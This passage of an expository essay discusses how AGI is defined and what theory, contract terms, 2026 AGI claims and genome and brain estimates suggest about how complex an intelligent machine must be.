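Gignac and Szodorai criticise most of these definitions. They say the professors only listed examples of intelligence, and that Chollet singled out learning, which is one ability among many. They define intelligence as a maximal capacity to achieve novel goals, meaning goals the person or machine has not practised. In 2024 they judged that AI systems had mostly shown achievement and expertise, which can come from practice. Their definition is hard to apply to a language model because outsiders seldom know everything it trained on.

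The choice of definition can greatly change an upper bound on complexity. In the early 1980s, a chess program for the Sinclair ZX81 home computer fitted into 672 bytes, or 5,376 bits, though it left out castling and a few other rules. If playing chess were enough for intelligence, the initial design would need at most 5,376 bits, plus the software built into the computer. Karpathy's $100 chatbot is about 1.7 million times as large, and few of the definitions above would clearly count it as intelligent.

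### Whether the disagreement can end

Aguilera Briones doubts that better machines will settle the argument. He draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described certain concepts in politics, art and morality as "essentially contested". Competent speakers never stop disagreeing about such a concept, because applying it is partly a way of praising something. Calling a painting art, for instance, is usually a way of praising it. Calling something intelligent is also a compliment, and intelligence has many components that people can rank differently. Aguilera Briones claims only that intelligence partly fits Gallie's account. Gallie also required the people who disagree to recognise a shared exemplar, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do in this case.

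He tested the idea on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He sorted definitions by what they count as an achievement and applied each group to evidence from 2024 and 2025. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on stages of capability, profiles of human abilities or learning efficiency did not. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing workers. A sixth position rejects the yes-or-no question.

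Aguilera Briones selected and scored the definitions alone, as he points out, so the exercise illustrates his argument but doesn't confirm it. The split could also disappear, because a machine that satisfied every serious definition would leave much less to argue about, even if Gallie was right about art. But to find the *simplest* intelligent machine, people would still have to agree about smaller and weaker systems, where the definitions diverge.

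Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a mathematical case that no system is general in itself. A system is general only relative to a set of tasks, a way of scoring them, a budget of time and computing power, and a distribution μ that says how often each task comes up. He measures the generality of a system A with budget B as its expected score,

G<sub>μ</sub>(A; B) = E<sub>τ∼μ</sub>[Π(τ, A; B)],

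where τ is a task drawn from μ and Π is the system's score on it. Suppose that a system averages 0.95 on written tasks and 0.10 on physical ones, and that it needs 0.80 overall to count as general. If 83% of the tasks are written, it scores 0.806 and passes. If 82% are, it scores 0.797 and fails, though nothing about the system has changed.

Majumdar proves more generally that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy the property. He also rejects two popular ways of avoiding the choice. "Human-level" doesn't specify the tasks, because people differ in schooling, culture and tools. "Able to solve any problem" is an impossible standard, because no algorithm can solve certain problems, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. If the problems are limited to those a machine can solve, the definition depends entirely on that limit. In Scientific American's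 *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural."

The sensitivity to small changes is not a strong objection, because every pass mark has it. The height limit on a fairground ride does, for example, and height is still well defined. A system that scored above 0.80 on every task would also pass under any distribution of those tasks. The dependence on a chosen set of tasks is harder to avoid. Anyone who estimates how complex a "general" machine must be has already decided which tasks matter and how much, even if they never state it.

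### Working without a definition

Many researchers reply that science doesn't need to define its terms in advance. Wang largely accepts this. Physics, chemistry and biology acquired their boundaries gradually, and good definitions often come only when a field is mature. He doesn't want anyone to stop work until the AI community agrees on a definition. But he thinks every researcher who sets out to build an AI already has a working definition, stated or not, which shows in their choice of goals and tests. Some of these definitions are better than others, so he doesn't think the lack of agreement justifies adopting an arbitrary one.

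The history of temperature suggests that a property can be measured before it is explained. People built useful thermometers long before physicists explained temperature by the motion of molecules, and the instruments agreed well enough to show that they measured something real. Similarly, people who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others. Wang warns against assuming the same of machines. People have roughly similar innate abilities, so better problem-solvers have usually been better learners, but a programmer can build a machine that excels at an IQ test and can do nothing else.

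Undefined terms are also less of a problem for doing research than for estimating its end point. A chemist could study acids for years without knowing exactly which substances were acids, but would have needed to know that before starting to count all possible acids.

### The claims of September 2026

After OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). His post on X also cited the Nvidia hardware used to train the model (Kanchwala, *'AGI Has Arrived'*). It was his second such declaration of the year. The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more tentative about AGI, saying, "For me personally, I do think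 we're there."

Both men profit from such news. Aguilera Briones argues that a financial interest makes a criterion less suitable as a public standard, though not false. But neither statement named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society, a research organisation, pointed out on 10 September in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

The AGI Society therefore checked GPT-6 Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. These included Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test and a test in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar house, as well as measures of game playing, robotics and autonomous driving. The critic Gary Marcus, responding to Huang, cited ten varied tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen, where success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The society found that none of these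 tests was generally accepted, and nobody had directly tried the model on some of them.

GPT-6 Astra's scores varied widely between tests. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar environments, it scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 had warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. A defender of Huang and a sceptic could both quote these scores accurately, and Majumdar would say that each had chosen a distribution of tasks.

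It was also unclear which system the claim was about. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and the company then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. The society warned against crediting one system with what several had done. For the same reason, if the claim rests partly on the work of other models, any upper bound on complexity drawn from it has to include their size too.

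### AGI in a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft had to define AGI because money depended on it. OpenAI describes AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Under the original terms of their partnership, Microsoft's licence covered only technology that came before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. The words "most" and "outperforms" are imprecise, so the board had considerable discretion in that decision.

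In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had also agreed to define AGI financially, as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. This definition is exact and simple by Carnap's standards, but far from the term's ordinary use. Profits depend on prices and competition as much as on ability, so a rival with an equally good model could push them below the threshold.

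OpenAI and Microsoft then made their agreement depend less on the term "AGI". In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would still end once the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 they agreed that the payments would continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

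## What mathematical definitions imply about complexity

A mathematical definition of intelligence leaves less to judgement than a definition in words, such as OpenAI's, and it lets us prove results about how complex a system must be to satisfy it. Depending on the conditions, a system that satisfies the definition can be hardly longer than the definition itself, or too large to fit in the observable universe.

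### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and the coins and the payout are part of the environment. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the games. If they are biased, an intelligent player should eventually notice and change the guess.

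The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>.

Here μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. (In the coin game, the prizes would have to shrink from round to round.) V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with every additional bit, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. Multiplying each expected reward by its weight and adding up the results (Σ) gives the total, Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), which lies between 0 and 1.

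Suppose there were only three environments, with invented complexities. In the first, which takes 2 bits to describe, an agent with two buttons earns reward for pressing the left one. In the second, which takes 3 bits, it earns reward for pressing the button it didn't press last time. The third, chess, takes 10 bits, though the real figure would be far higher. The weights are then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024.

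| Agent | Left button (weight 1/4) | Alternating buttons (weight 1/8) | Chess (weight 1/1,024) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.288 |
| Learner that remembers its last action | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.338 |

The simple learner's score, for example, is 0.9/4 + 0.5/8 ≈ 0.288. The chess program is perfect at the hardest game but comes last by a wide margin. *Universal Intelligence* similarly ranks IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

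The formula has no terms for people, bodies or the agent's internal workings, so in principle it applies to anything that can receive signals and act. But nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

### No free lunch

Legg and Hutter had to give some environments more weight than others, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments add up to infinity. Even for a finite set, equal weights would make a poor definition. The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory state that every learning method has the same average performance over all possible problems when the problems are weighted equally.

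For example, suppose a machine is given the binary digits 1, 1, 1 and has to predict the fourth. Of the sixteen possible sequences of four digits, two begin this way, 1111 and 1110. If all sixteen are equally likely, the machine will be right half the time whether it predicts that the pattern will continue or break. More experience doesn't help, because even after a million 1s the two possible next digits are still equally likely.

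Weighting the sequences by simplicity removes the tie. If the shortest program for the unbroken sequence is two bits shorter than the one for the broken sequence, the unbroken sequence gets four times the weight, and the predictor that continues the pattern is right 80% of the time.

Legg and Hutter defend this preference with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They note that intelligence tests already reward this preference for simplicity. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also gives these four values for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which would be marked wrong on a test.

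The theorems still apply to universal intelligence, which avoids giving all agents the same score only because it gives simpler environments more weight. Majumdar uses the theorems to argue that no system is general in itself. Whether this weighting is appropriate depends on the world. In a world of coin tosses, the agent with the highest Υ would predict no better than any other. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) writes that, to the extent that learning from examples succeeds, its success is a contingent fact about the universe.

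### Changing the language

How simple an environment is depends on the programming language that describes it. Universal intelligence halves an environment's weight for each bit added to the shortest program that describes it, so ten additional bits divide the weight by 1,024. Legg and Hutter nevertheless thought the choice of language hardly mattered, because of the invariance theorem.

For example, in a language with a short command for chess, chess might take 2 bits and the two button games 10 and 11. The chess program would then score 0.25 and the learner that remembers its last action would score 0.9/1,024 + 0.9/2,048, or about 0.001, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

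Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this can happen to any ranking. For every agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some language gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. In one of their examples, 99.9% of the weight falls on a single environment where the agent's first action brings either full reward forever or none. Every agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and all others score below 0.001. The remaining environments share the last 0.1% in their usual proportions, which is equivalent to making each of their programs about ten bits longer. So a language that differs from an ordinary one by only a few bits can make the score depend almost entirely on an agent's first action.

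Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural and hope that somebody will find a principled way to exclude them. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by favouring languages that other languages can imitate easily, but the probabilities his method needed do not exist. In practice, nobody would choose a language that rates an agent as highly intelligent for doing nothing, and most ordinary languages would probably rank a general learner above a chess program. The ranking of two serious systems with different strengths might well depend on the language chosen. Leike and Hutter conclude that the theory is relative to the choice of language.

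The language therefore affects an estimate of complexity in two ways. It changes the length of a given machine's program, as it did for Karpathy's chatbot, and under this definition it also changes which machines are intelligent.

### Searching for a program that passes

Suppose that somebody settles on a language and writes a definition of intelligence as a computer program T. It takes any candidate program, runs it through a set of environments for a limited time, and returns "pass" or "fail". A short intelligent program then follows almost immediately:

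1. Go through all possible programs in order of length, starting with the shortest.
2. Run T on each one.
3. Stop at the first program that passes.
4. Run that program from then on.

If any program can pass, the search is certain to find one. The searcher consists of T and a few instructions for the loop, so

length of the searcher = length of T + c,

where c is the length of the loop. Nothing in this sum depends on how long the passing program is.

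Υ can't serve as T because it isn't computable, but a simplified version can. T might run the candidate in every environment whose program is at most 1,000 bits long, stop each run after a million steps, and require at least a certain weighted score. Such a test could plausibly fit in a hundred lines of forty characters, or 32,000 bits. With another 8,000 bits for the loop, the searcher would be 40,000 bits long, less than 2% of the length of Karpathy's code.

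Suppose the shortest program that passes T has a billion bits. Although the 40,000-bit searcher behaves exactly like that program once its search is over, it fails T because T has to limit how long a candidate may run. Without a limit, a candidate that never answered would keep the test going forever. The searcher far exceeds the limit, since it has to test up to 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> candidates before it acts, a number with about 301 million digits. The minimum length is therefore a billion bits if the machine must respond in time, and at most 40,000 bits if it has unlimited time to prepare.

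Both answers fit Chabris's question about the initial design, since he set no time limit. The search counts as a crude form of learning, in which a short design turns itself into a much longer system. But Chabris asked for human abilities, and T would have to detect those. If T is Turing's game, the interrogator is part of the test, and a computable version needs a program that judges as well as a person. That program might be as long as an intelligent machine's own program, in which case the argument gives no useful bound. The bound is small only when the definition of intelligence is short.

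The formula for Hutter's best-known agent, AIXI, fits on one line. At every step, AIXI considers all programs that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, and gives each a weight that halves with every additional bit of length. It then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. By definition, no agent has a higher universal intelligence, provided that AIXI and the measure use the same programming language. However, no computer can carry out this calculation, so AIXI has no program length despite its short formula.

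Hutter also designed a computable variant, AIXI<em>tl</em>, which considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per decision. AIXI<em>tl</em> itself takes on the order of t × 2<sup>l</sup> steps per decision, and 2<sup>l</sup> has 302 digits when l is 1,000.

AIXI could have a high average score over all possible environments and still cause a fatal crash on Earth, because even with unlimited computing power it would start out knowing nothing about Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. Google's car software would do far worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but much better on the road, because its designers built in a good deal of knowledge.

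The mathematician Warren Smith reached similar ideas and learned of Hutter's work only after writing his own. In *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (and consequences)* (2006), Smith based his definition on problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. He constructed a program that is "asymptotically uniformly competitive", meaning that given enough time it does about as well on every kind of problem as any rival does. Smith called the obvious versions useless in practice because of their "enormous constants of inefficiency", and did not know how far anyone could improve them.

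In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a method that shows where such constants can come from. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program of n bits about 2<sup>−n</sup> of the computing time. The method is slower than the best program by only a constant factor, however large the problem. But if the best program has 100 bits, that factor is about 10<sup>30</sup>, so the method takes around 40 billion trillion years to do what the best program does in one second.

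### A table of every reply

A machine at the opposite extreme would store everything and do no thinking. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined that programmers had written a sensible reply to everything an interrogator could type, at every point in every possible conversation. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would do as well in Turing's game as the people who wrote the replies, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence of its own. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the machine produces it.

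The table for even a short conversation would be immense. Suppose the interrogator types 500 characters in all, about a hundred words, which is reasonable for five minutes of typing and reading. English text contains roughly one bit of information per character, because so much of it is predictable. There are then about 2<sup>500</sup>, or 3 × 10<sup>150</sup>, plausible things the interrogator might type. If each stored reply has 50 characters of eight bits, the final replies alone take up

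3.3 × 10<sup>150</sup> × 400 ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>153</sup> bits.

Physicists estimate that the observable universe could hold at most around 10<sup>122</sup> bits of information. The table would need about 10<sup>31</sup> times that much, and even more if it covered interrogators who type nonsense. Turing guessed that the same game would take 10<sup>9</sup> bits.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this growth to defend Turing's test. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he granted that Block's machine is logically possible, but proposed that intelligence should require the ability to converse sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A machine that passes a test of reasonable length almost certainly meets this condition, because a lookup table for such a test would not fit in the universe. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About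 Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson similarly argued that philosophers often ask only whether some program could pass the test, when the table makes the answer trivially yes. He thought the interesting question was whether a program could pass using time and memory that grow only moderately with the length of the conversation, say with its square or cube.

One objection is that this changes the definition only to exclude an awkward example. In a large enough universe, Block's table would still talk like a person, and some people will feel that its size is irrelevant to whether it thinks. But compactness also separates understanding from memorising in other cases. For example, a pupil who can multiply any two numbers knows something that a pupil with a very long list of products doesn't.

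Chess already has tables of this kind. They give the outcome with best play for every position with up to seven pieces, and a standard set takes up about 18 terabytes. The program that calculated them is at least a million times smaller. The tables are long, but their Kolmogorov complexity is low because a short program can reproduce them. Similarly, if a conversational program of a billion bits had produced all the replies in Block's table, the table's shortest description would be little more than a billion bits, even though writing it out would take 10<sup>153</sup> bits.

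A lookup table can achieve a high universal intelligence score. Leike and Hutter assume that rewards far in the future count for little. A machine can therefore store AIXI's choices for the first k steps, do anything afterwards, and still come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score if k is large enough. Such a table exists as a mathematical object, though nobody could compute its entries.

The complexity of an intelligent machine therefore depends on how much time and memory the definition allows:

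| Machine | Length when written out | Work needed | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | A one-line formula, but no program | Infinite | A requirement that a computer can run it |
| Search program | About the length of the definition | Impossibly long search before the first reply | A limit on time |
| Lookup table | Exponential in the length of the conversation | One lookup per reply | A limit on memory |
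| Compact, fast program | Unknown | Feasible | Nothing |

Most people who ask how complex an AI must be are asking about the last row. A definition that sets no limits on time and memory gives figures for machines nobody could build or run.

### Legg's lower bound

All of these figures are upper bounds. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives one of the few lower bounds, for a much simpler task than conversation. A program produces an endless sequence of binary digits, and a predictor guesses each digit from the ones before it. The predictor has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data.

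Some very complex sequences are easy to learn. If a sequence starts with a million random digits and continues with 0s for ever, a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the millionth digit. But for every predictor, there is some sequence on which it gets every digit wrong. We can construct this sequence by running the predictor and always writing the opposite of its guess. For example, take a predictor that guesses 0 at first and afterwards repeats the last digit it saw. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0. The result is 101010…, a simple alternating sequence that this predictor gets wrong every time.

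The program for the troublesome sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse each guess. Its complexity is therefore at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the predictor's complexity and c is a small constant. Now suppose the predictor p can learn *every* sequence of complexity up to n bits. It can't learn the troublesome one, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. Hence K(p) + c > n, or

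K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that can learn to predict every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must have a complexity of nearly a million bits. Legg showed that this bound is close to the best possible, because a predictor of about n + 2 log<sub>2</sub> n bits is enough. It stores the number of programs of up to n bits that produce digits for ever. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side, waits until that many have produced enough digits, and predicts the next digit using one that matches the digits so far. For n = 1,000, this takes about 1,021 bits plus a constant.

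This is consistent with the search argument, because the stored number supplies information that no search could find. A program can't find a suitable predictor by testing candidates, since no program can check whether a candidate will eventually learn every sequence up to n bits.

Legg also proved that any consistent set of axioms has a threshold m, above which nobody can use those axioms to prove that any particular such predictor learns every sequence up to n bits, for n greater than m. His reasoning resembles Chaitin's. If such a proof existed for a large n, a short program could search for it and print the predictor. This is impossible because the predictor would be far more complex than the program that produced it. Legg put the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and language. He inferred that developing very general predictors must at some point become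 mainly experimental.

Legg's result suggests that a powerful learner can't be simple, and he extended it to agents that seek rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring them. Its implications for real machines are less clear, because the sequences that force a predictor to be complex take extremely long to generate. Legg proved that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps to produce once n is large enough. For 300 digits, that limit is 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> steps, far more than any computer will ever perform. A short predictor with unlimited time can therefore learn every endless sequence that a practical program can produce, and for these sequences the lower bound on the predictor's complexity shrinks to a constant.

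The difficulty returns if the predictor's time is also limited. A predictor that takes one second per digit fails on some sequence that takes only slightly more than one second per digit to generate. Legg expected the analysis to be much harder with time limits on both the predictor and the sequence generator, and he didn't attempt it.

Requiring a predictor to learn every sequence also sets a standard that people don't meet. A pseudorandom number generator can be written in a few thousand bits of code, and nobody can predict its digits by looking at them. Legg's theorem gives a lower bound on the complexity of a universal predictor, and a machine with human abilities doesn't have to be one.

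### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

A more recent argument directly addresses human-like AI, and concerns the work needed to find such a program rather than the program's length. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presented a proof that nobody can create human-like AI by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. In the proof, an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. She also has a fixed amount of memory, K bits, for the finished program.

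To succeed, Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than choosing at random. If 10 of the 100 possible behaviours in some situation are human-like, a random choice is right 10% of the time. The required margin over chance can shrink as the situations become more complex, for example to 1/n for situations that take n bits to describe. At n = 1,000, a success rate of 10.1% would be enough.

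The proof links her task to a problem known to be hard. In that problem, one sees examples of inputs labeled 0 or 1 and must decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some efficient program of at most k bits labels every input correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable on standard assumptions, meaning that the work needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. When the size n is 100, a method that takes n<sup>2</sup> steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2<sup>n</sup> needs about 10<sup>30</sup>.

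Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. They suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the examples from Hirahara's problem and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did better than chance, a good program must exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, there almost certainly isn't one. This procedure would solve an intractable problem quickly, so the fast learning method can't exist. They conclude that AI systems built in the near future will be "decoys" that differ from people in exponentially many situations, and they present the result as a reliable lower bound on the real difficulty of making human-like AI from human data.

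Guerzhoy found a gap between the proof and this conclusion. In the informal description, Dr. Ingenia learns from a distribution of *human* situations and behaviours, but the proof requires her method to work for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess players nearly always make legal moves, for instance), and a method could exploit that structure and still fail on Hirahara's artificial examples. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn everything that is easy to compute, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s.

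To show that the argument must be wrong somewhere, Guerzhoy replaced "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning this task is also intractable, although neural networks learned it years ago. It would even imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable. Guerzhoy therefore rejects the lower bound as well. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier by assuming perfect data and setting a low standard, but harder by requiring success on arbitrary distributions.

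The objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands, but the claim could still be true, and Guerzhoy doesn't say he has shown that human behaviour is learnable. The success of any one system can't refute a theorem about how work grows as situations get longer. But the theorem doesn't establish how long situations must be before that growth matters, so even a correct version might allow machines that match people in every situation they ever meet.

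In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution, a physical process that produced organisms with human language. If producing them were intractable, then either the standard assumptions about hard problems are wrong or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. The argument doesn't rule out such an event, since observers could exist only where one had happened, but Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the assumptions. Evolution didn't learn from recordings of human behaviour, so its success doesn't show that Dr. Ingenia's method would work.

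A repaired proof would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. It would also have to account for the built-in assumptions of real learning methods, which can make a structured problem easy even when a blind search would be hopeless. Van Rooij and colleagues specify human behaviour only as whatever Dr. Ingenia's data contain. Without a precise definition of "human-like", proving that a human-like machine is out of reach is as hard as saying how large it must be.

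## Estimating from the human genome and brain

People are an example of intelligence even without a definition of it, so the length of a complete set of instructions for building a person is an upper bound on the length of the instructions an intelligent machine needs. The obvious place to look for such instructions is the human genome, which biologists have fully sequenced since Turing compared his child machine to hereditary material.

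### The length of the genome

One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the units of DNA, and each is one of four kinds. Two bits can distinguish four kinds, so the copy holds

3.1 billion × 2 = 6.2 billion bits,

or 775 million bytes at eight bits per byte. Most cells carry two copies, one from each parent, but these are nearly identical, so describing the second adds little.

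The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the genome contained far less useful information. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he started from 800 million bytes and removed repetition, such as the short Alu sequence, which occurs hundreds of thousands of times. This left 23 million bytes, which he noted was less than Microsoft Word. By 2010 his estimate was 50 million bytes, and he attributed the reduction from the full genome to lossless compression, which allows a computer to restore the original exactly.

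Compression software doesn't come close to either number. The science writer Dynomight reports in *How Much Information is in DNA?* (2025) that the best programs that work on a single genome shorten it by about 25%, to about 580 million bytes. Other programs save more than 99%, but they store only a person's differences from a reference genome. The reference contains everything people have in common, including whatever makes them intelligent, so a builder starting from nothing would need the reference too.

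Kurzweil's 23 million bytes are about 3% of 800 million, close to the share of human DNA that many biologists then thought had any function. The figure makes more sense as a guess at how much of the DNA matters than as the size of a compressed file. Dynomight proposes to measure exactly that, by asking how short the DNA could become and still produce a person who looks and behaves the same. His guess is that at least 75% could go, but not more than 98%. Of the 12 billion bits in both copies, that leaves 240 million to 3 billion, or 30 to 375 million bytes. (The essay itself gives twice as much, because its last sum counts the two bits per base pair twice.)

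The figure of 775 million bytes is much firmer than 23 million because we know that the full genome works. The smaller figure leaves out 97% of the genome, which is justified only if that part does nothing, and nobody has tested whether a person can develop without it.

### Smith's six kilobytes

Warren Smith (2006) reached a far smaller number in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, a companion to his paper on the mathematical definition of intelligence. He estimated the number of bits at each stage as information passes from DNA through RNA and proteins to the brain, and on to speech and books. He reasoned that each count is probably too high, so the lowest count gives the best estimate. He found the fewest bits in the network of chemical reactions that runs a cell.

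His simpler model has 33,000 chemicals, made up of 23,000 proteins (one per gene) and 10,000 others. He assumed that two other chemicals, on average, directly affect how fast the amount of each one changes. Picking two out of 33,000 takes about 29 bits. Smith allowed another 48 bits for the strengths of the interactions and 5 for the starting concentration, which makes

33,000 × (29 + 48 + 5) ≈ 2.7 million bits.

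Smith's own total is 2.4 million, apparently because he used natural logarithms where the formula needs logarithms to base two. The error hardly matters, since he thought the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. In his second model, each piece of RNA that a cell cuts out of a gene's transcript or splices together with others also helps to regulate the cell. That raises the number of chemicals to 414,800 and his total to 32.4 million bits.

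Humans and chimpanzees share about 98% of their DNA, so Smith then divided each estimate by 50 to assign only the remaining 2% to intelligence. This gave 48,000 bits (6 kilobytes) in one model and 648,000 bits (81 kilobytes) in the other.

The division assumes that chimpanzees are not intelligent. Smith makes this explicit by describing his result as the blueprint for a human-like brain "as opposed to some unintelligent animal". But chimpanzees make tools, learn from one another and solve new problems, and they would have considerable intelligence under several of the definitions in use. This last step therefore relies on a definition of intelligence, which the estimate was supposed to avoid. Without the division, the figures are about 290 kilobytes and 4 megabytes.

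Dividing by 50 would be questionable even if chimpanzees had no intelligence. Smith's 6 kilobytes are like a software update, which can be small because the user already has the program it changes. AI developers don't already have the equivalent of a chimpanzee to modify. The 98% figure also refers to matching letters of DNA rather than matching parts. According to the genome comparison Smith cites, only 29% of genes code for exactly the same protein in both species, although the typical protein differs very little.

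As a check, Smith reworked an estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum. A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 kinds, so specifying a chain of 300 takes 1,297 bits. Two chemists had found that about one in 10<sup>11</sup> random chains could bind ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. If the same fraction can do any other given job, a suitable chain can be identified by its position in a fixed list of random chains, which takes only 37 bits. For 23,341 genes, the total is 1.7 million bits after doubling to allow for regulation.

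This is close to Smith's 2.4 million, but it extrapolates from one chemical function to all of them, as he admits. The short description also depends on a long search, because someone has to test about a hundred billion chains to find a protein before they can write down its position in the list. A program that searches for an intelligent program is likewise shorter but needs more computation.

Smith's figures are rather speculative best guesses, although he calls them upper bounds. An upper bound requires a description that works, and nobody has written out his equations for a human cell, let alone grown a simulated brain from them.

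| Estimate | Size | What it describes | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome, one copy | 775 megabytes | All the DNA | Upper bound, given a cell and an environment |
| Genome after lossless compression | About 580 megabytes | The same | The same |
| Dynomight | 30 to 375 megabytes | The shortest DNA for the same person | Best guess |
| Kurzweil | 23, later 50 megabytes | The useful DNA | Best guess |
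| Smith, before dividing | 290 kilobytes or 4 megabytes | The chemical network of a cell | Best guess |
| Smith, after dividing | 6 or 81 kilobytes | What turns an "unintelligent" ape into a human | Best guess, useless without the ape |

### The dispute between Kurzweil and Myers

In August 2010 Kurzweil gave a talk about reverse-engineering the brain, and the biologist PZ Myers attacked a press report of it. The dispute was partly a misunderstanding. The report gave Kurzweil's predicted date as 2020 instead of 2030, and readers thought he meant that engineers could work out the brain's design from the genome. Both men agreed that this could not be done. Kurzweil claimed only that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. The neurologist Steven Novella reviewed the exchange in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) and agreed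 more with Myers. Critics have raised three separate objections to the genome argument, some of which weaken it more than others.

**DNA does nothing without a cell to read it.** In the terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the genome is a program in a language whose interpreter is a living egg. To run it on a computer, someone would have to add a simulation of the egg and its chemistry, so

length on a computer ≤ length of the genome + c,

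where c is the length of the simulator. The known laws of physics fit on a few pages. If computing time were unlimited, c might therefore be modest, apart from a description of the egg itself. But no computer could follow every atom of a growing child for years. A usable simulator would need shortcuts, and nobody knows how much code they would take.

This means 775 megabytes is not a valid upper bound on the length of a practical computer program. It is a weaker objection to the idea that the instructions specific to a brain are mostly in the DNA. Worms and oak trees read their DNA with much the same machinery as humans and nearly the same genetic code, so the machinery is unlikely to contain much information specific to human brains.

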